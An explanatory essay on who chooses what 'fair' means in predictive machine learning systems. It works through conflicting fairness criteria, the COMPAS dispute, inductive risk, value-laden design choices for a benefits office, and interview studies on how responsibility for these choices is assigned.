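# Who decides what fair means in a machine learning system, and how the trade-offs are disclosed

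## Why a machine learning team has to choose what fair means

Machine learning fairness is the branch of computer science and statistics that studies how predictive models treat different groups of people. Such models help banks decide who gets a loan, courts decide who waits for trial in jail, employers decide whom to interview, and welfare offices decide whose claim to investigate. Researchers have proposed dozens of fairness criteria, which are measurable conditions, such as equal false positive rates, that a model must meet across groups to count as fair. Most of the criteria sound reasonable on their own, but outside a few special cases they cannot all hold at once. A team that builds a model therefore has to choose among them, and each choice favours some people over others.

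### From a record to a decision

These systems usually work in two steps. First, a learning algorithm takes records of past cases with known outcomes, such as loan applicants' incomes, debts and whether they repaid. It fits a function to those records. Given a new person's record, the function produces a score, which estimates the probability that the person has, or will have, the outcome. The best possible score for a record is the share of people with that record who have the outcome. Real models only approximate this share because no dataset has enough people with every combination of characteristics.

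In the second step, somebody sets a threshold, and the system flags everyone who scores above it. The textbook chapter *Classification*, by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, gives the example of body mass index, a score calculated from height and weight. A threshold of 30 could be used to flag people at risk of diabetes. The right threshold depends on how much worse one kind of error is than the other. If both are equally bad, a threshold at a probability of one half produces the fewest errors. In the chapter's lending example, a bad loan costs the bank six times what a good one earns. On average, such a bank breaks even on applicants with a six in seven chance of repaying, about 86%, and loses money on those with a lower chance.

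A bank can estimate this ratio from its accounts, but a court has no such records. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) cites estimates that missing a future reoffender is from 2.6 to more than 15 times as bad as wrongly flagging someone who would not reoffend. If the ratio is 2.6, the court should flag everyone with more than a 28% chance of reoffending; if it is 15, the court should flag everyone above about 6%. More data on defendants would not settle which estimate is right. Setting the threshold is a value judgement, meaning a choice that the evidence does not settle and whose options affect people differently. Philosophers of science call this problem inductive risk.

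In *On Prediction-Modelers and Decision-Makers*, Scantamburlo, Baumann and Heitz (2023) insist on separating prediction from decision. A score affects people only when someone acts on it, and the same score can lead to quite different decisions, since a bank considers the interest rate and its business strategy as well as the chance of repayment. In their view, only the whole decision system can properly be called fair or unfair, not the model alone. The two steps are often carried out by different people, and sometimes by different companies. The developer is the person or team that builds the prediction model. The decision-maker is the person or body that turns predictions into decisions about people and is accountable for those decisions.

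### The table of right and wrong decisions

Once the outcomes are known, every decision falls into one of four cells.

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Has the outcome | True positive | False negative |
| Does not have the outcome | False positive | True negative |

All the relevant measures here are shares of people in these cells. In the formulas below, Y = 1 means the person has the outcome, and D = 1 means the system flags the person.

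| Measure | In words | As a probability |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | The share of a group that truly has the outcome | P(Y = 1) |
| True positive rate | Among people who have the outcome, the share correctly flagged | P(D = 1 given Y = 1) |
| False positive rate | Among people who do not have the outcome, the share wrongly flagged | P(D = 1 given Y = 0) |
| Precision | Among people flagged, the share correctly flagged | P(Y = 1 given D = 1) |
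| False positive share | The wrongly flagged people as a share of the whole group | P(D = 1 and Y = 0) |

The false positive rate and precision are easy to confuse because both concern wrong flags, but they have different denominators. Someone who has done nothing wrong would want to know the false positive rate, which is the chance that the system flags such a person. An official with a list of flagged names would want to know the precision, which is the share of those names that are flagged correctly. A third measure, the false positive share, divides the number of wrong flags by the size of the whole group, and it can rank two groups in the opposite order from the false positive rate. A group with a base rate of 50% and a false positive rate of 20% has a false positive share of 10%, while a group with a base rate of 10% and a false positive rate of 15% has a share of 13.5%.

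Whether being flagged harms or helps a person also depends on the system. A fraud flag is a burden, but job applicants want a hiring model to flag them, so the error that hurts them is the false negative. Chouldechova notes that the US federal courts use a risk score to direct efforts at reducing reoffending, so a high score may bring something closer to a benefit.

### Three families of criteria

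*Classification* sorts the long list of criteria into essentially three families. A is the group a person belongs to, and S is the score.

The simplest family requires equal selection rates: the system flags the same share of each group, whatever the outcomes turn out to be.

P(D = 1 given A = a) = P(D = 1 given A = b)

Independence, also called demographic parity or statistical parity, requires equal selection rates across groups. It suits settings where all groups have an equal claim to whatever is on offer. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) describes a similar rule of thumb in American employment practice, which treats a selection rate below 80% of the most favoured group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. But demographic parity ignores who gets selected within each group. A company can satisfy it by picking carefully from one group and carelessly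 from the other, at the same rate, and the careless picks then give their group a bad track record.

Equal error rates, or separation, requires both the true positive rate and the false positive rate to match across groups. Each rate compares only people with the same outcome.

P(D = 1 given Y = y, A = a) = P(D = 1 given Y = y, A = b), for y = 0 and for y = 1

Requiring equal error rates across groups is attractive because it takes into account who is harmed by mistakes. One objection is that it treats the recorded outcome as the measure of what people deserve, and that record may itself reflect past injustice. Another is that when base rates differ, even the best possible predictor generally has unequal error rates, so equalising them can mean predicting less accurately for some group than the data allow.

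The third family, sufficiency, requires that among people with the same score, the same share of each group has the outcome.

P(Y = 1 given S = s, A = a) = P(Y = 1 given S = s, A = b)

For a plain flag, this requires equal precision across groups. A somewhat stronger version, calibration within groups, also requires scores to match actual rates, so that in each group, 70% of the people who score 0.7 have the outcome. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) gives a practical reason to care about calibration. If 80% of the people who scored 0.7 in one group had the outcome, but 60% in the other, anyone using the score would have a clear incentive to treat people with identical scores differently by group.

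Of the three criteria, sufficiency is the one that ordinary training tends to produce, at least roughly, without any fairness step. This happens whenever the algorithm can infer group membership from the data, which it usually can even after the developer deletes the column for race or sex. A team that has never discussed fairness has therefore often ended up with sufficiency by default.

### Why the criteria conflict

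Chouldechova showed that a single identity ties the measures together. Take a group of N people with base rate p. The system correctly flags N × p × true positive rate of them. By the definition of precision, there are (1 − precision)/precision wrong flags for every correct one. Multiplying the two gives the number of wrong flags, and dividing that by the N × (1 − p) people without the outcome gives the false positive rate:

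false positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − precision)/precision × true positive rate

The equation holds for any rule that flags people, whatever method produced it. Suppose two groups of 1,000 people have different base rates, and the model has 60% precision and a 60% true positive rate in both.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People with the outcome (base rate) | 500 (50%) | 200 (20%) |
| Correctly flagged | 300 | 120 |
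| All flagged | 500 | 200 |
| Wrongly flagged | 200 | 80 |
| People without the outcome | 500 | 800 |
| False positive rate | 40% | 10% |
| False positive share | 20% | 8% |

A person in group A who does not have the outcome is four times as likely to be wrongly flagged as a similar person in group B, even though no one has treated group A more harshly at any step. The factor of four is the ratio of the two groups' values of p/(1 − p), which are 1 for group A and 0.25 for group B.

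If the team equalizes the false positive rates, another measure becomes unequal. If it raises group B's false positive rate to 40% and leaves the true positive rate unchanged, the system flags 440 people in group B, of whom 120 have the outcome, and precision there falls to 27%. If it instead lowers group A's false positive rate to 10% while holding precision at 60%, the system flags only 75 of group A's 500 true cases, a true positive rate of 15% compared with group B's 60%. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives a milder example, with base rates of 50% and 30%, in which equalizing error rates lowers one group's precision from 68.5% to 53.9%.

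Requiring equal selection rates also creates conflicts when base rates differ. A group's selection rate is p × true positive rate + (1 − p) × false positive rate, where p is its base rate. If both error rates match across groups, the gap in selection rates equals the gap in base rates multiplied by the difference between the true and false positive rates. That product is zero only when the base rates are equal or when the flag is useless because it is equally likely for people with and without the outcome. Calibration conflicts with equal selection because a calibrated score averages to the base rate in each group. The score would average 0.5 in group A and 0.2 in group B, and two sets of scores with different averages cannot have the same distribution.

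Kleinberg and colleagues proved a companion result for scores, before anyone applies a threshold. They required scores to be calibrated within each group and to meet two balance conditions: people who have the outcome should get the same average score in both groups, and so should people who do not. If those two averages are x and y, and p is the share of a group that has the outcome, calibration requires p × x + (1 − p) × y = p in each group. When p differs between the groups, the only solution is x = 1 and y = 0, which means perfect prediction.

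All three conditions can therefore hold only when base rates are equal or prediction is perfect. When base rates are equal, giving everybody the same score always meets all three, but such a score doesn't help with any decision. Kleinberg and colleagues also showed that the conditions can hold approximately only when the data come close to one of these two exceptions. Their theorem applies to human judges and loan officers as much as to software. The identity leaves slightly more room for a yes-or-no flag, because a system that never wrongly flags anyone has a false positive rate of zero in every group, whatever the base rates, though few useful systems achieve this.

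One apparent way out is to keep a calibrated score but apply a different threshold to each group, chosen so that the error rates match. This is arithmetically possible, sometimes with a little randomisation, because calibration describes the score, while the error rates depend on who is flagged. But the flag then has a different precision in each group, and the decision-maker has to openly hold groups to different standards, which many people object to.

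Psychologists and statisticians proposed similar definitions for educational and employment tests in the 1960s and 1970s and found them incompatible. In *The Pokémon Theorem*, Smola and Smola (2026) proved more generally that no finite checklist of criteria can certify a system as fair, because some further criterion fails whenever the two groups' data differ at all, even with equal base rates. They also showed that the worst remaining violation shrinks as a well-chosen checklist grows. Adding criteria therefore helps, but a team cannot avoid choosing what fair means by promising to satisfy every criterion on a list.

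### The COMPAS dispute

The conflict became public in 2016 over COMPAS, a score that the company Northpointe (now Equivant) sold to American courts to estimate how likely a defendant was to reoffend. That May, the investigative newsroom ProPublica reported that the score was biased against Black defendants. According to ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, its reporters obtained two years of scores from the sheriff's office in Broward County, Florida, matched them to criminal records, and checked who had a new arrest within two years. Scores run from 1 to 10, and the reporters counted 5 and above as higher risk. The figures below come from their published counts.

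| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Base rate | 51% | 39% |
| Share flagged | 59% | 35% |
| True positive rate | 72% | 52% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| Precision | 63% | 59% |
| False positive share | 22% | 14% |

ProPublica based its case on error rates, finding that among people with no new arrest, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have a higher-risk label. Northpointe pointed to the score's precision, arguing that a higher-risk label meant about the same for both groups, so judges could read it the same way. Other researchers defended the score because it was calibrated. ProPublica replied that the company was describing how the product served its customers, mainly judges, and that the score looked very different to defendants wrongly classified as future criminals.

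Both sides calculated correctly. The identity reproduces the two false positive rates exactly from the other rows and shows why they differ. With equal precision and equal true positive rates, the difference in base rates alone would have made the false positive rate for Black defendants 1.6 times that for white defendants. The actual ratio is 1.9, mostly because the score also correctly flagged a larger share of reoffenders among Black defendants than among white defendants. Chouldechova checked other cutoffs, including the higher one that some critics of ProPublica preferred, and the imbalance persisted.

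*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that ProPublica had assembled its data incorrectly, which inflated the overall two-year reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. This distorts the base rates and precision in the table but barely affects the error rates. A deeper problem is that reoffending is measured by arrests. If police watch one community more closely than another, part of the difference in base rates may come from policing rather than offending. Testing for equal error rates or for equal meaning of a score cannot reveal this, because both tests take the recorded outcome as given. Testing for equal selection rates cannot reveal it either, because that test does not use the outcome.

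According to a Washington Post article (2016), the disagreement centred on "a subtle ethical question", what it means for an algorithm to be fair. That seems right, because the vendor and its critics each had a defensible criterion, and nobody had publicly chosen between them before the scores reached the courts. Northpointe's defenders nevertheless presented their criterion as the proper standard, as if it followed from statistics alone. This is a hidden value judgement, meaning a value judgement that someone presents as a purely technical step or that others mistake for one.

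Green (2022), in *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness*, objects to this framing, arguing that the dilemma arises because analysts look only at the moment of decision. Reformers could instead reduce the social disparities that make base rates differ, or reduce the harm that follows from an unfavourable decision, and for some systems they may conclude that no algorithm should be used. This is a good reason to keep "do not build it" among the options. But a team whose model is going into use next month must still choose a definition of fairness, since base rates will not have converged by then and the identity will still hold. Making unfavourable decisions less harmful is still valuable because it lowers the stakes of that choice.

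### Who might choose, and what they would have to say

Four parties have some claim to a say. Developers know what the model can do and which combinations of rates are achievable. Domain experts, such as caseworkers, doctors or loan officers, know the field and what happens in practice when someone is flagged. The affected people are those the system makes decisions about and the groups they belong to, and they live with its errors. Regulators write and enforce the rules that forbid some options. The decision-maker may employ the domain experts, the developers, or both. With COMPAS, Northpointe was the developer and the courts were the decision-makers. The defendants had the most to lose from a wrong flag, and ProPublica argued for them only after the system was in use.

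Published advice differs on who should choose. Brookings' *Fairness in machine learning* leaves the decision to the system's human designers, ideally before release, and recommends that they involve several stakeholders because the right measure depends on the context and the values at stake. Scantamburlo and colleagues hold the decision-maker responsible for decisions and their consequences, and the developer responsible for providing a sound prediction and all the information the decision-maker needs to address fairness. Neither position settles how much weight a caseworker's or defendant's view should have when it conflicts with the designer's.

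The people who choose what fair means must also explain their choice, and reporting one favourable number is not enough. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* points out that reporting a single metric can obscure the trade-off practitioners most need to see, where a gain on one measure, or for one group, means a loss on another. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, adds that in small groups a single figure is noisy enough to raise false alarms. An adequate statement about COMPAS would have had to give the error rates and the precision side by side, explain that different base rates prevented both from being equal across groups, and name whoever had decided which inequality defendants would have to accept.

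## Finding the choices that contain a value judgement

The fairness criterion is one of several choices that determine who is harmed by a model's errors. Before a team can compare false positive rates, it has to decide what the model predicts, which past cases to train it on and which groups to compare. Any of these decisions can shift harm from one group to another. The first task is therefore to list every choice in the project that contains a value judgement.

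### A test for each choice

A choice contains a value judgement if someone with the same evidence, methods and resources could reasonably have chosen differently, and if the options differ in their effects on things people care about, such as money, health or liberty.

Many choices fail this test. If a clerk entered the same claim twice, deleting the duplicate fails the first condition because nobody has a good reason to keep it. Choosing between two database programs usually fails the second, because claimants fare the same either way. Without a test like this, a team would have to list every line of its code.

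A choice can contain a value judgement whether or not the team intended one. For example, researchers often choose randomised trials purely for their rigour. These trials are good at measuring a treatment's average effect but poor at showing who gains and who loses, so if most researchers choose them, a government that cares about inequality will find little useful evidence. Similarly, a developer who uses a dataset because it is already on the server has made a value judgement if another suitable dataset would have led the system to flag different people.

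Developers sometimes deny that their work contains value judgements. *Data Science as Political Action* (Green, 2018) describes a paper that used neural networks to classify crimes as gang-related. When critics challenged the paper over the harm it might do to minority communities, one of its senior authors replied, "It's basic research." Green concludes that data scientists are political actors and should ground their work in a politics of social justice. The test supports a more modest demand, since a developer with no view on social justice can still list the choices that affect people.

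### Why the risk of error brings values in

The best-known argument that technical work contains value judgements starts from inductive risk. It opposes the value-free ideal, the view that moral and political values should play no part in deciding whether evidence supports a conclusion. The motive for the ideal is democratic, since governments rely on experts' findings, and experts whose values shape those findings end up setting goals that voters and their representatives should set.

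Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, set out the argument. He knew that defenders of the ideal had an answer to the usual complaints. They agreed that choosing a research problem involves values, but said that this happens before the science begins, and they regarded personal bias as a fault to minimise. Rudner therefore looked for a value judgement inside the scientific method itself:

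1. Scientists, as part of their job, accept or reject hypotheses.
2. Evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis. As Douglas (2009), in *Science Wars and Policy Wars*, puts it, there is always a gap between the evidence and the theory.
3. A scientist who accepts a hypothesis must therefore decide that the evidence is strong enough.
4. How strong is strong enough depends on how serious a mistake would be.
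5. Judging the seriousness of a mistake is an ethical matter, so scientists make ethical judgements as part of their job.

Rudner argued that a factory inspector should demand very strong evidence before accepting that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient, but can accept weaker evidence that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Statistical conventions can hide the choice of how much evidence to require. A researcher who tests at the customary 5% level accepts a one-in-twenty risk of seeing an effect where there is none. Rudner quoted a textbook's remark that there is "nothing sacred" about the customary levels.

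Rudner focused on when a scientist accepts a conclusion. Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, argued that scientists run the same risk earlier, when they choose a method, classify their data and interpret the results. Her main case is a 1978 study that regulators relied on heavily. Toxicologists at Dow Chemical gave rats dioxins, a group of industrial pollutants, and looked for tumours. Pathologists examined the same slides of female rats' livers in 1978, 1980 and 1990, and reached different tumour counts. In 1990, seven pathologists could not agree and settled the matter by majority vote.

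Someone had to decide how to count the borderline slides. Counting them as harmless makes dioxins look safer and puts public health at risk if the count is wrong, while counting them as cancerous may burden industry with needless regulation. The 1990 count led Maine to relax its rules. Hiding each rat's dose from the pathologists might have spread their errors evenly, but most of the borderline cases were in the two higher-dose groups, where the rats' livers showed visible damage. Douglas allows values to help decide how much evidence is enough, but does not count them as evidence, because a pathologist who hopes that dioxins are safe has no more reason to think so.

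In *On Predicting Recidivism*, Biddle (2020) applied this work to machine learning. He argues that recidivism algorithms contain values in much the same way as human decisions do, because their designers have to make trade-offs, some of which affect certain groups more than others. In Rudner's terms, the hypothesis is that a particular defendant will reoffend. Wrongly accepting it may keep someone in jail, and wrongly rejecting it may leave a future victim unprotected. An inspector can require stronger evidence for a more dangerous product, but a developer who fixes a threshold sets one standard of evidence for every defendant the system scores.

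### Whether reporting uncertainty is enough

Defenders of the value-free ideal reply that scientists can state how probable a hypothesis is, without accepting or rejecting it, and let others decide whether to act on it. Rudner answered that a scientist who states that the probability is 70% has accepted the hypothesis that it is 70%, and could be wrong about that too.

Later defenders improved the reply by arguing that an expert can keep weakening a claim until nobody could reasonably doubt it. Toxicologists, for example, can give a range for the safe dose of dioxin, repeat the analysis with several models and significance levels, and explain which result follows from which assumption. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change asks its authors to do something similar, and they can say when they understand a process poorly. A claim with enough qualifications can be about as certain as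 the claim that coal burns. It could still be false, but only in ways that no official needs to worry about. This seems a good answer to Rudner for expert advice. It also suits the stage before launch, when a developer can show the decision-maker what would happen at each of several thresholds.

Reporting a range or adding a qualification does not avoid the value judgement in a live system with a fixed threshold. Once the system flags a claim, an investigator opens a case, and the claimant is investigated however the result was qualified. *Inductive Risk*, an overview of the debate, notes that even on its narrow reading the argument applies where accepting a conclusion has foreseeable practical consequences and where neither withholding judgement nor deferring to someone else is desirable. A system that sorts thousands of claims a month meets those conditions.

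If caseworkers see a score instead of a flag, they can set the threshold themselves, but the score still depends on the developer's earlier choices. Douglas raises this objection against the philosopher Ernan McMullin, who held that the people who apply science should weigh the consequences of error. In Douglas's view, they cannot weigh risks that scientists took earlier and never mentioned. A developer also cannot present every combination of options. Seven choices with three options each produce 3⁷, or 2,187, possible systems, so somebody has to decide which few the decision-maker will see.

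### The problem and the target

The inventory should cover at least seven choices: the problem, the target variable, the labels, the groups, the criterion, the threshold and the baseline. For the problem, the team should ask what the system is for and what the organisation could do instead. *Problem Formulation and Fairness* (Passi and Barocas, 2019) describes universities that use data to get the best students for the least financial aid. A university can split one needy student's $20,000 scholarship into four $5,000 discounts for wealthier applicants who will pay the rest of the fees, and take in an extra $240,000 over four years. A model that predicts how applicants respond to discounts could be equally accurate for rich and poor and still help move aid from the poor to the rich. The university's analysts may see the task as an ordinary optimisation problem.

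The target variable is the recorded quantity that the model predicts. It usually stands in for something harder to measure, so it matters what the target misses and for whom. For example, an employer looking for good sales staff may choose to predict sales figures because they are easier to record than a pleasant manner. Passi and Barocas, following earlier work by Barocas and Selbst, give three reasons why the choice of target affects fairness. The target may be unevenly distributed across groups, measured less accurately for some groups, or harder to predict for some groups from the available data.

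They also watched a team choose a target. One of them worked for six months in the data science team of a large American company, and the study drew on more than 50 interviews. A subsidiary, which they call CarCorp, collected the details of people with poor credit who wanted car loans and sold them to dealers. A manager asked the data scientists to improve the "quality" of these leads. The staff first agreed that a good lead was someone a particular dealer would lend to, which meant matching people with dealers. But few dealers shared their lending decisions, so the team changed the target to whether a person's credit score was above 500. Market analysis and word of mouth suggested that this was the level that mattered. CarCorp had scores for only about a tenth of its leads, and only as ranges. Many of these fell between 476 and 525, where the models did little better than chance, and the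 company halted the project.

The two targets would have treated borrowers differently. Matching gives people with very low scores a chance of reaching whichever dealer is most likely to lend to them, but it repeats the dealers' past preferences, including any prejudices. The credit-score version excludes everyone with a score below 500, though it might introduce dealers to customers they would otherwise have overlooked. Passi and Barocas do not think either is clearly fairer. The team changed the target because it lacked data, and never explicitly debated the ethics of the change. This is one company's experience, though the researchers saw similar dynamics in its other projects.

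A well-known case of a badly chosen target comes from American health care. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, studied a widely used commercial algorithm that helped health systems find patients who needed extra help. At the same risk score, Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients, with more signs of uncontrolled illness. The algorithm predicted health-care costs, and because Black patients had less access to care, less was spent on them than on equally sick White patients. Costs are easy to measure and the data are plentiful, which helps explain why cost could seem a neutral measure of need.

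Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that removing the disparity would raise the percentage of Black patients receiving additional help from 17.7% to 46.5%. Ragnedda and Ruiu (2026), in *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score*, instead attribute this rise to replacing cost with a closer measure of need. A team that switches to a better target should not assume that doing so will close the whole gap. Ragnedda and Ruiu are more convincing when they warn that an audit may simply certify an unequal policy if it begins after the institution has chosen its objective.

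Checking the health-care algorithm's predictions against cost alone could easily have missed the problem. *Toward Operationalizing Pipeline-aware ML Fairness* (2023) describes a simple test of whether the proposed target also predicts related outcomes. Here, that would have meant checking whether predicted cost tracked illness equally well for Black and White patients.

### The labels and the groups

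The model learns from labels, which are the recorded outcomes of past cases. The team should ask who recorded them and which people have no record. A developer can easily treat labels as plain facts, as with the arrest records behind the COMPAS figures. Passi and Barocas point out that if the labels contain errors, testing the model on data with the same errors will not reveal them. Data cleaning can hide similar judgements, since somebody has to decide which records are too unreliable to keep.

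The choice of groups affects whose treatment could differ without the comparison showing it. Suppose a benefits office compares false positive rates by sex and by place of birth, and the four combinations are equally large.

| False positive rate | Born in the country | Born abroad | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 10% | 30% | 20% |
| Women | 30% | 10% | 20% |
| All | 20% | 20% | 20% |

Neither comparison shows a disparity, yet men born abroad are three times as likely to face a wrongful investigation as men born in the country. A team that compares whatever groups its database records may see that choice as a matter of data availability. Comparing every combination also has a drawback, because the groups get smaller and their rates noisier.

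### The criterion, the threshold and the baseline

When choosing a criterion, a team should ask which inequality will remain and whom it will affect. The judgement is easy to miss when a software package reports only precision by group, because the team then adopts equal precision as its criterion without discussing it. Mulligan, Kroll and colleagues (2019), in *This Thing Called Fairness*, blame the bitterness of the COMPAS debate partly on confusion about how people were assessing fairness. They want shared terms that reveal the political questions that design choices settle.

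Setting a threshold involves a value judgement about how many wrong flags are acceptable for one more correct one, even when managers base it on staffing, as they often do. If investigators can handle 1,000 cases a year, the system flags the 1,000 claims with the highest scores. If the last claim on that list has a 10% chance of containing an overpayment, the office is accepting nine needless investigations for each useful one at that point, and the ratio would have been different with half the staff.

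The baseline is whatever the team compares the model with. Suppose an office investigates 10% of all claims, and two groups of claimants are the same size.

| Method of selection | False positive rate, group A | False positive rate, group B |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | 13% | 5% |
| Model | 11% | 5% |
| Random selection | 10% | 10% |

Compared with the caseworkers, the model helps honest claimants in group A and harms nobody in group B. Compared with random selection, it makes honest people in group A slightly worse off and halves the risk for those in group B. The claim "less biased than our staff" depends on the choice of staff as the standard, even though it reads as a finding. Ragnedda and Ruiu would require an audit to report which alternatives the organisation considered and what would happen without automation.

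### An inventory for a benefits office

For example, an office that pays housing benefit to 20,000 households might want a model to pick the 1,000 it can investigate each year. The first version of its inventory might look like this.

| Choice | The team's first option | A reasonable alternative | Who would feel the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem | Find overpayments and recover the money | Find people likely to make mistakes and help them with the form | People who make honest mistakes |
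| Target | Any overpayment | Overpayments above €1,000 | People who report a small pay rise late |
| Labels | Past investigations, with every other household counted as having no overpayment | Investigations of a random sample | Districts that investigators visit often |
| Groups | Men and women | Combinations of sex, birthplace and disability | Small groups whose errors vanish in the averages |
| Criterion | Equal precision | Equal false positive rates | Honest claimants in the group with the higher base rate |
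| Threshold | The 1,000 highest scores | Every claim with at least a 25% chance of an overpayment | Honest claimants near the cutoff |
| Baseline | The caseworkers' current selections | Random selection | Groups that caseworkers already investigate more |

The office should fill in the table before it builds anything and return to it whenever the project changes. Passi and Barocas cite a warning that teams make many of these decisions quickly, before they know whether the project will succeed, and seldom revisit them. Some effects appear only in testing. Developers of a skin-lesion classifier, for instance, found that it relied on the rulers that often appeared in photographs of malignant lesions.

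The row on labels shows how much can depend on one entry. Suppose two districts have 1,000 households each, and 10% of the households in each district have an overpayment. Last year investigators checked 400 households in the north and found 40 overpayments, and checked 100 in the south and found 10. If the team counts every unchecked household as having no overpayment, the records show rates of 4% in the north and 1% in the south, and a model trained on them will tend to rate northern households as about four times as risky. A test on the same records would make this false difference look correct. Investigating 200 random households in each district would find about 20 overpayments in each and show that the rates are similar, but it would also put about 360 households with nothing wrong through an investigation.

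## Deciding who makes each choice

An inventory shows which choices contain value judgements, but somebody still has to make those choices. At the benefits office, the developer could settle all seven in an afternoon, or the director could insist on approving each one, and claimants might end up with quite different systems. Interviews with people who build such systems suggest that organisations often don't specify who should decide. A choice then falls to whoever reaches it first, usually a developer, or to whoever is paying.

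### When nobody assigns the choices

*Fairness and Accountability Design Needs for Algorithmic Support* (Veale, Van Kleek and Binns, 2018) reports interviews from late 2016 with 27 people who built, managed or bought machine learning systems for public bodies in five OECD countries. Several described how they had decided which personal characteristics a model could use. One tax agency followed constitutional law. At another, the lead modeller kept an informal list of variables to leave out, including age and location, although the law allowed both. A modeller in a justice ministry left out race on ethical grounds, even after a senior academic asked why the ministry was not using something so predictive. A contractor who built a knife-crime risk score for a police force trained versions with and without the sensitive variables and let the police choose.

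Depending on the organisation, lawmakers, a single employee or a client had decided the same kind of question. The modellers in these examples took fairness seriously, but an informal list protects taxpayers only while its author stays in the job. One police modeller's manager called the modeller "the single point of failure for the entire force". The interviews are ten years old. Veale and colleagues also looked for variety rather than a representative sample, so the interviews cannot show how common each practice was.

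In the Netherlands, developers made choices that depended on knowledge they often lacked. Dankloff, Skoric and colleagues (2024) spoke to 11 developers, managers and advisers for *Analysing and Organising Human Communications for AI Fairness-Related Decisions*. Ten of them worked on social security systems. Interviewees mentioned developers more often than anyone else for every task except using the finished model. Those tasks included balancing false positives against false negatives, which depends on what each error does to a claimant. One manager relied on the technical team's judgement about error rates and called the matter a grey area. A developer said that a municipality had helped to define the metrics, but that two members of the development team had made the final selection. It was not always clear who had the last word on whether to develop or use a system.

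The interviewees mentioned developers 189 times and the people in the data, who were nearly always citizens, 22 times. These counts are rough because a remark that citizens were missing also counted as a mention of them, so citizens probably had an even smaller part in the work than the counts indicate.

In companies, the customer may make the choice. For *Assessing the Fairness of AI Systems* (2022), Madaio, Egede and colleagues worked with 33 practitioners from ten teams at three technology companies. They interviewed a manager from each team, then ran workshops on planning a test that measures a system's performance separately for each group. Seven teams completed the workshops. One team was building a fraud detector for companies that run money-transfer platforms. The fraud specialists wanted a strict model, while the business side wanted one that flagged fewer clients. A team member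 said the dispute came close to "a literal fight". The developers brought both sides together, but did not include the people whose transfers the system might wrongly flag. The team eventually gave in to the business side, and its technical manager said that the customer defines the best metric.

The commercial side happened to want fewer flags, which probably helped honest customers. A client that profited from strictness would have pushed for more. The meeting did not address which groups would be wrongly flagged. Other teams in the study struggled to decide which groups to test first. Some favoured groups whose data they already had, or problems they could fix quickly. Several participants wanted senior management to issue a company-wide list, and Madaio and colleagues thought these participants might be hoping their employers would make the decision for them.

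For *Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle*, Boufaied, Nguyen and De Souza Santos (2025) interviewed 26 practitioners whose projects spanned 23 countries. They did not mention fairness in their invitations, to avoid attracting people with a special interest in it.

| What participants described | Number out of 26 |
|---|---|
| Technical staff and domain experts interpret the fairness requirements | 9 |
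| Teams from several departments interpret them | 7 |
| Management interprets them | 4 |
| The organisation keeps no official record of them | 10 |
| Fairness plays no part in trade-offs with performance, usability or deadlines | 16 |
| Fairness is negotiable in those trade-offs | 6 |
| Fairness is a core value in those trade-offs | 4 |

One data science manager said that fairness lost priority unless somebody made it a product requirement. The figure of 16 may overstate the problem for public services, because many participants worked in fields such as telecommunications and image recognition, where a mistake may not deprive anyone of income. All four groups of researchers spoke only to people who build, manage or buy the systems. Claimants and defendants might have given a different account of who listened to them.

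### The problem of many hands

When nobody has clear authority over a choice, it is hard to find anyone who will take responsibility for the result. Dankloff and colleagues call this the problem of many hands. It arises when organisations split the management of a system among several parties, some of them outside firms, so that each can truthfully say the outcome was not theirs.

Suppose the benefits office investigates a woman who reported a small pay rise two weeks late. The data officer supplied the records that the developer requested. The developer predicted overpayments of any size because nobody had asked for anything else. The head of investigations set the cutoff score at 25% because that produced about as many cases as the staff could handle. The investigator opened a case because the woman's claim scored above it. None of the four decided to investigate people who report small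 pay rises late.

Sometimes a contributor can show that their choice made no difference to the outcome. Suppose the woman's score was 34%. The broad target had added 6 percentage points, and labels from a district that investigators visited often had added another 6. Correcting either choice alone would have left her score at 28%, still above the cutoff, so whoever made that choice can say that she would have been investigated anyway. Correcting both would have lowered it to 22%, and she would not have been investigated.

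These excuses are persuasive partly because "responsible" can mean several things. A person makes a causal contribution if their action helped produce the outcome. A person has authority to decide if their yes or no settles the choice. Someone with a duty to inform must tell the decision-maker what they need to know. Liability means having to answer for harm, for instance by paying compensation.

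One person can have any of these without the others. Investigators whose past visits became the labels made a causal contribution to the model but had no authority over it. An engineer interviewed by Boufaied and colleagues put the delivery deadline first but told her supervisor or customer which fairness problems remained. That meets a duty to inform and leaves the decision to someone else. A director may be liable for a system she has never examined. Causal contributions are nearly always spread among many people, so they are a poor guide to who should have made a choice. An office can avoid relying on them by assigning the authority before work begins.

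### What the developer and the decision-maker owe each other

Scantamburlo and colleagues offer a detailed way to assign it. They start from their view that fairness belongs to the whole decision system rather than to the prediction alone, and they use a bank to explain why. Let p be an applicant's chance of repaying, α the profit on a repaid loan, β the loss on a default, and γ what the bank would earn by using the money elsewhere. On average, lending earns p × α − (1 − p) × β, and refusing earns γ. The bank therefore does better by lending when

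p > (β + γ)/(α + β)

In the earlier lending example, α is 1, β is 6 and γ is zero, so the threshold is about 86%. If the bank could earn 0.2 elsewhere, the threshold rises to 6.2/7, or about 89%. With the same model, the bank now also refuses everyone whose chance of repaying lies between those two figures. If one group has more people in that range, the gap between the groups changes. A system can therefore meet a fairness criterion at one threshold and fail it at another.

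Predictions and decisions also need different tests. A bank that makes a loan eventually learns whether its prediction was right, because the borrower repays or defaults. No later event can show in the same way whether a decision was fair.

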